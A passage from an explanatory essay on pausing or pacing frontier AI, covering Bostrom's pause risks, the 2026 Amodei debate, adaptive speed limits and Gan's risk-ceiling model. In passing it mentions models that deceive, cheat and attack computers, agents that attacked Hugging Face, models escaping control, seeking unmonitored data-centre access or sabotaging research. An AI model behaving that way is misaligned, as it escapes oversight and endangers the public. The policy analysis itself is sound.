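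Pauses in training also allow more computing power to accumulate. Suppose the computing power available for a training run doubles every year. After a three-year pause, a developer could train a model with eight times as much computing power as its last one. Without the pause, it might have trained three models in that time, each with twice the computing power of the one before, and found faults in each before starting the next. The jump would be smaller if companies bought fewer chips because they could not use them for larger models, or if they had to resume in steps. Safety research would also have had three years to improve, though only on existing models.

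Bostrom thinks limited agreements might avoid some of these problems. If American and Chinese projects were nearly level and getting close to dangerous systems, both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their largest AI centres were idle. A full international ban with tight enforcement would stop development everywhere, but it could become permanent. With weak enforcement, work would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries.

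### What could go wrong, and what could go right

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. The opposite effect is conceivable in each case, though he mentions only a few of these benefits, such as more money for safety research as an alternative to a pause.

| Possible harm on Bostrom's list | Possible opposite effect |
|---|---|
| An early pause seems pointless, and people refuse a later one | Practice makes a later pause quicker and better |
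| Bad rules add paperwork without reducing danger | Governments have time to write better rules than they would after an accident |
| Work moves to secret projects or less careful countries | Those projects slow down without leading models to copy |
| An exemption for national security shifts AI work to the military | A pause that includes the military slows an arms race |
| Nobody heeds the warnings, no disaster follows, and those who gave them lose credibility | An accident confirms the warnings, and people listen next time |
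| The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic importance | It draws attention to a danger that rival countries share |
| Countries cheat on an agreement or accuse each other of cheating | Inspections reduce suspicion |
| Recession and pessimism increase conflict | Slower change gives workers time to adjust |
| Existing dangers last longer because better AI is not there to reduce them | Defenders have time to prepare for the AI that already exists |
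| Enforcement leads towards a totalitarian state | A pause stops one company or government from gaining too much power through AI |
| Chips and algorithms improve during the pause, and AI then jumps ahead | Investment in chips falls, and safety research moves ahead |
| Campaigners become extreme or violent | A lawful pause reassures people who felt ignored |
| AI companies unite against safety researchers | Companies pay for more safety research to avoid a pause |
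| A short pause becomes permanent | Competition ends the pause before the safety work is done |

The entries differ in probability, and some of their opposites are more likely than others, so the number of entries is not evidence that a pause would do more harm than good. Who pauses matters more. Bostrom prefers a pause in which a leading company uses up its own lead. This needs no enforcement agency and avoids many of the harms. A government moratorium can last longer but brings more of these harms, including a shift towards military work. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to last too long if it results from a broad political movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

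### The dispute of autumn 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress but not a halt. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers that matter. By 2026, models could deceive, cheat and attack computers, so he believed an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. He feared that within six to 12 months, agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet.

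A delay of a year or two would be longer than Amodei's own estimate of the American lead, so the plan requires China to slow down as well or the lead to grow. Amodei proposes to work on both. He wants coordination among companies in democratic countries, followed by talks with authoritarian governments. Some of the coordination between companies would need government support for legal reasons. He also supports limits on chip exports to China and measures against the theft and unauthorised distillation of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

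Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. Employees of the leading companies wrote an open letter on the subject, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) refers readers to it if they ask what pacing means. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), President Trump opposed a slowdown because the United States had to keep its lead over China, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If he is right about how much the winner gains, the prisoner's dilemma describes the situation well. But his argument holds only if the winner keeps control of its AI, which Amodei doubts. It is also weaker against a delay shorter than the American lead than against one of several years.

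Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Beijing has reason to be suspicious, since a slowdown combined with chip controls would keep China in second place. The controls may protect the American lead during a delay, but they may also make China less willing to take part. China could still gain from an agreement if it also fears losing control of its own systems.

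Other critics see a commercial motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for customers and investors is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of an AI video company, argues that regulating the largest developers would let them write the rules and keep newcomers out.

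A leading company may well gain from regulation that preserves its lead. The work of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gives another reason for a company to ask for regulation while continuing to race: common rules relieve it of the pressure to cut safety. A proposal can serve Anthropic's interests and still reduce the danger. Anthropic's unilateral postponement is somewhat better evidence of sincerity than the essay, because rivals did not have to match it.

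Some critics want far more than a delay of a year or two. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

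By the end of November, the United States and China had arranged a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A White House accord had recommended steps similar to Amodei's evaluators, and Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. These arrangements do not slow anyone down, though evaluators could check whether companies keep to a later agreement. Amodei now wants binding rules because a single noncompliant company could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

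Anthropic may extend its postponement if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's September essay, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The essay allowed development to continue, so the releases do not contradict it, but they suggest that Hassabis's support has not yet made Google slow down.

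## Speed limits, risk ceilings and deadlines

Most of the rules so far apply to one decision at a time. A government can also set limits before anyone knows how dangerous the next AI systems will be. It can cap how fast a developer scales up, how much danger a developer may create each month, or how long safety measures may delay development. Other companies and countries can plan around such a limit, unlike a voluntary pause.

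### A cap on growth

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides at each date how far to scale up a new technology. The firm learns about harms and benefits from wider use and from waiting, since some effects become clear only with time. It cannot scale the technology back down. It cares less about the harm than society does, or gains more from success. A regulator sees some of the evidence, but the firm may have seen more.

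The release table illustrates the difficulty this creates. Suppose the firm receives all the benefits but bears only a tenth of the damage. For the firm, release is then worth 100 if the system is safe and −100 if it is dangerous, while delay is worth 80 and −5 respectively. The firm prefers delay only if the probability of danger is above 17.4%, whereas delay is better for society above 2.1%.

| Probability of danger, known only to the firm | Firm prefers | Better for society |
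|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | Release |
| 10% | Release | Delay |
| 30% | Delay | Delay |

The regulator cannot tell the first two cases apart, because in both the firm wants to release the system and would claim that the risk is 1%. But the regulator can trust a firm that chooses to wait, because evidence that worries a firm bearing so little of the damage would worry society too.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if it made the decision using only its own evidence, and forbids the firm to go further. Below the limit, the firm chooses freely and pays no tax. The limit rises faster when the evidence is reassuring and stops rising when the evidence is alarming.

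Their first theorem is that no other rule has a better worst case, whatever the firm might learn and however much its interests differ from society's in the assumed direction. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, it scales up to the limit, as the regulator would have chosen. If the firm knows more, it can depart from this only by going more slowly, which on average leaves society at least as well off.

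A regulator that puts the probability of danger at 5% would delay the system in the table. Society loses about 10 from the limit if the firm privately knows that the probability is 1%, but the limit saves 77 if the firm knows that it is 10%. The rule resembles maximin, but its worst case concerns what the firm knows and wants. To set the limit, the regulator still needs a probability that the technology is dangerous.

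Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) explain in *Robust Technology Regulation* why a tax, though less forceful, can fail to do the same job. They use an earlier model in which the firm learns only by doing. If only rare disasters reveal a danger, every step without one makes the firm more confident. The firm may become just confident enough to keep paying a rising tax, but not confident enough for society to want it to continue. The possible loss then has no upper bound. The best rule in that model is a fixed fee, no further tax on research, and a hard quota that the regulator adjusts only when its own beliefs change. This resembles a regulatory sandbox.

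### Keeping to the limit later

A rule is time-consistent if the regulator will never want to replace the rest of it partway through. Rules often fail this test. A firm may slow down or speed up to influence what the regulator does next, or the regulator may lose its reason to carry out a threat once the technology has spread.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's second theorem is that the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best worst-case guarantee, provided that the technology has a finite number of possible scales. Other rules can have the same guarantee, but they aren't time-consistent. For example, a rule might set the same limit but charge the firm less if it grows right up to the limit. This discount would tempt a firm with private bad news to keep growing, so the regulator would later want to remove it.

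The two theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The technology is either good or bad. More of it is always better in the first case and always worse in the second.
- Nobody can reverse an increase in scale.
- The firm and the regulator start with the same probability that the technology is good, and the regulator never knows more than the firm.
- The firm is at least as willing as society to take risks with the technology.
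- There is one firm, and it obeys the limit.

The second assumption fits models with publicly downloadable weights better than models that a company can withdraw. The third is doubtful if a regulator sees test results from several companies or intelligence reports about attackers. The theorem on time consistency also assumes that the regulator's goals stay the same, so it does not apply if a new government cares less about the danger.

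Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them. In hindsight, they think the public call in 2023 to pause large AI experiments was premature, because scaling up has since taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. They show that their results still hold if waiting gives people time to make a bad technology safe. The time this takes is the central unknown in a second model.

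### Danger from having a model and from advancing

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) combines two promises that a regulator might make. One is a risk ceiling, a fixed limit on the hazard of catastrophe that a developer may create. The other is that no stage of development will arrive more than a stated number of months late. This deadline represents the lead over a rival country. The paper is a single-author preprint from November 2026. Gan used AI software to help derive the algebra and write the simulations, and checked the output himself.

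The model divides the hazard into two parts. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability, which may escape or act against its developer's intentions for as long as it exists. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. The total hazard per month is

(h + kv) × e^(−S),

where h is the monthly hazard of having the current model, k is the hazard per unit of capability gained, v is the number of units gained per month, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves both kinds of hazard.

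Slowing down prolongs the state hazard, the risk from having the current model, but does not by itself change the step hazard, the risk from advancing to the next level. If a developer takes 10 months to reach the next level, having its model adds 0.5 percentage points of risk a month, and the advance adds 3 points, the total is about 8 points. At half the speed, the developer has the model for 20 months, which adds 10 points and brings the total to about 13. The slower path is therefore more dangerous unless the extra safety research lowers its total risk by more than about 38%. A full pause prevents the step hazard for as long as the pause lasts, but the state hazard continues.

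Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a ζ above 1 to represent danger that rises faster than the speed of progress. Gan's model leaves this danger out, so in that model extra time helps mainly by allowing more safety research.

### Working through the scenario

Gan's numerical scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. The risk ceiling is a hazard of 4.92% a month for three companies combined, or about 1.6% each.

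Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month. This is a rate, so it can exceed one. If it stayed constant, a catastrophe would be 94% likely within a month. The rest is arithmetic:

- 2.82 is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
- With all computing power devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.
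- The deadline allows a delay of 12 months, which makes 30 months available in total.

The work takes 17.2 months, well within the 30 available, but it takes longer if safety research is less productive than Gan assumes. If productivity is below 57% of the assumed level (17.2/30), no policy can keep both promises.

Reaching 57% does not guarantee success, because a developer that uses all its computing power for safety research never builds the final model. Gan therefore proposes that the developer do only safety research for 12 months and then follow its original 18-month schedule. Computing power quadruples during those 12 months, so the capabilities research that once took half of the developer's computing power now takes an eighth. The developer uses the remaining seven-eighths for safety.

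This policy meets both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. It is unknown whether any policy can do so between 57% and 69%. At 69%, the policy's risk of catastrophe is 8%. Gan compares this with a 75% risk at full speed, but the 75% applies when safety research is as productive as assumed, in which case the policy's risk is 2%.

Customers receive no service for all 30 months. They lose everything they would have had in the first two years, but only 13% of the total value over five years, because the model assumes that services improve and expand very quickly. A real company would have trouble paying for its computers without customers, but the model ignores this and assumes that computing power grows regardless of the rule.

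If the regulator can be sure that safety research is as productive as assumed, it can use a version of the rule under which customers lose less. The developer learns for 7.5 months and then gives customers 39% of its computing power. Customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value and about half of the two-year value. The remaining risk is 8%, even though safety research is more productive than in the first case, because the developer does only as much of it as the ceiling requires.

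### Judgments as inputs

The main inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals that the AI Futures Project, a research group, published in August 2026. The 18 months, the 75% risk, the three companies and the year of available delay are the group's judgments, not measurements, and it gives them "for the sake of example".

The productivity of safety research is even less certain. The AI Futures Project guessed that a good system of risk limits could lower the danger from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates that each month of research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard, leaving 36% of it after a year. (A 75% risk corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39. Taking 36% of that and adding the small hazard of the pause gives 0.51, or a 40% risk.) Whether the promises are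 possible therefore depends on a productivity figure derived from a guess about a different policy.

Many people would reject the 75% risk figure. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. The calculation gives the same thresholds of 57% and 69% with risks of 25%, 10% and 5%. This offers limited reassurance, because Gan lowers the ceiling in step with the risk, to 0.18% a month when the risk is 5%. If the ceiling stayed at 4.92%, it would be much easier to meet at these lower risks.

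### Ceilings, compute shares and pauses

The AI Futures Project describes four ways to slow American companies down:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers and train nothing.
- **Compute shares.** At least 70% of computing power serves outside customers and at least 25% goes to safety research, which leaves about 5% for making models more capable.
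- **A lag.** Companies may use AI for their own AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier.
- **A risk ceiling.** Each company may create at most, for example, a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by independent assessors.

A risk ceiling fixes the hazard but leaves the length of the delay uncertain. The other three leave the risk uncertain but fix how companies use their computers and models, which in Gan's model also fixes when each stage of development arrives. Gan compares this with the choice in environmental economics between a pollution tax, which fixes the price of pollution but leaves the amount uncertain, and a quota, which does the reverse.

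The simulations below show the difference. In each case, the risk at full speed is 75%, and the rule causes a 12-month delay if safety research is as productive as assumed. During the pause, the company keeps serving customers and moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety research.

| Rule | Delay if research is as productive as assumed | Delay at a quarter of that productivity | Risk if research is as productive as assumed | Risk at a quarter of that productivity |
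|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 12 months | 52 months | 64.5% | 95.1% |
| Compute shares | 12 months | 12 months | 16.4% | 59.7% |
| Pause with safety research | 12 months | 12 months | 20.2% | 54.5% |

The ceiling does worst here because the simulated developer advances at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, then slows just enough to stay there, spending many months at the highest permitted hazard. A developer that learned first and then followed the original path would meet the same ceiling with the same delay, but the risk would be only 2%. A ceiling's effect therefore depends on how a developer complies with it. By itself, a hazard ceiling of 4.92% a month allows a total risk of 77% over 30 months, slightly more than the full-speed risk it is meant to reduce.

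Gan suggests that a regulator could limit the total hazard instead. To keep the risk over 30 months to 10%, for example, three companies would have to average about 0.12% a month each, far below the AI Futures Project's example of 1%.

If safety research achieves nothing, fixed compute shares raise the risk by about 5 points, because developers spend longer with dangerous models. Under the same assumption, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by about 5 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the developer later moves through the most dangerous stages faster. The pause could instead raise the risk if rapid progress is disproportionately dangerous.

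The AI Futures Project prefers a well-run ceiling to fixed shares because shares add most of their time early, when models are weaker. It thinks time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research. Bostrom favours a late pause for similar reasons. In Gan's main scenario, however, the best time to start a 12-month pause is at the beginning, because early knowledge protects every later model. Starting in the tenth month is best only if safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve and half of the early knowledge goes out of date. Even then, waiting lowers the remaining risk only from 30% to 27%.

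Some proposals limit how long a release can be delayed but set no limit on the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) comments on a framework under which a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have to evaluate each advanced model before release. The center could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the evaluation missed its deadline. Developers would know the longest possible wait, but the protection would depend on whether the evaluators had enough staff to finish in time.

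### Who could measure a 1% monthly hazard

Nobody can establish a 1% monthly hazard by counting catastrophes, because a company that creates this hazard has a 70% chance of going three years without one. It would take about 25 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that a constant hazard was below 1% a month, but the hazard an AI company creates changes with every new model.

The AI Futures Project would give several independent assessors the same access as a company's employees and take a weighted average of their estimates of risk. The assessors would examine the company's plans for the coming period, including what it would do if a training run produced a more capable model than expected, or if it caught a model trying to get unmonitored access to its data centre. The AI Futures Project notes that an existing risk report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models,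 contains no numerical estimates of risk, which a ceiling would require.

Assessors may also disagree too much for an average to mean anything. In research that Koh and Sanguanmoo cite, the 75th-percentile estimates of AI's extreme risks among experts and forecasters were about 100 times the 25th-percentile estimates. If one assessor puts a company's monthly risk at 0.1% and another at 10%, the ordinary average is about 5%, five times the 1% ceiling. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 1%, so whether the company had to stop would depend on which average the law prescribed.

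Aviation regulators set much stricter limits. The AI Futures Project notes that the US aviation authority allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% monthly hazard is about 14,000 times as high per hour, for a far worse outcome. But engineers can test aircraft parts thousands of times and learn from past crashes, while an AI assessor would be estimating the chance of something that has never happened.

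Inspectors can check compute shares more easily than risk estimates, though they would have to distinguish safety research from work that makes models more capable. To address this, the AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from their safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would then pay the full cost and give the benefits to its rivals. Compute shares are also harder to manipulate than subjective risk estimates. Companies would press assessors to lower these estimates, and a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

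But compute shares don't reward a company for a safer design. Under a risk ceiling, a company that chose a safer but less efficient method would be allowed to advance further, and one that caught its model sabotaging research would have a reason to withdraw that model instead of just slowing down. A regulator could start with compute shares and move to a ceiling if assessors' estimates began to agree. The AI Futures Project recommends roughly this order.

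### A fixed ceiling and case-by-case decisions

A risk ceiling does not account for benefits. With the values in the release table, a rule that forbids release when the probability of danger exceeds 1% would hold back a system with a 1.5% probability of danger, although release has an expected value of 83.5 and delay only 78. The same rule can also be too lenient. If delaying a safe system would lose only 1 instead of 20, delay is better than release at any probability of danger above about 0.1%, but the rule would still allow release at 0.5%. A regulator that compared the expected values of release and delay each time would avoid both errors if its estimates were good.

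The case for a fixed ceiling is that those estimates may be biased toward release. The developer knows most about the benefits and has an incentive to exaggerate them, and no single release may seem dangerous enough to oppose. Under a ceiling, the benefits no longer count in the decision. Developers can also plan better, because they know before starting a project how safe the system must be. These advantages are greatest for catastrophic risks to outsiders who have not accepted them. They are smallest for ordinary faults, where a mistaken release does limited damage, possibly less than a mistaken delay.

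A fixed ceiling also has to hold when keeping it would give rivals an advantage. The AI Futures Project would relax the American limit if China sped up, and Anthropic's revised pause commitment similarly depends on its competitors. This may be sensible, but it differs from Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive limit, which changes only with evidence about the technology. If a limit also depends on a rival's progress, companies have a reason to exaggerate how close the rival is.

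Gan's calculation suggests a way to reduce this problem. A government that announces a risk ceiling could also announce the longest delay it will accept, and which limit it will relax if safety research proves too weak to meet both. Otherwise it would have to choose while a rival was catching up and the developer was pressing for permission to continue.
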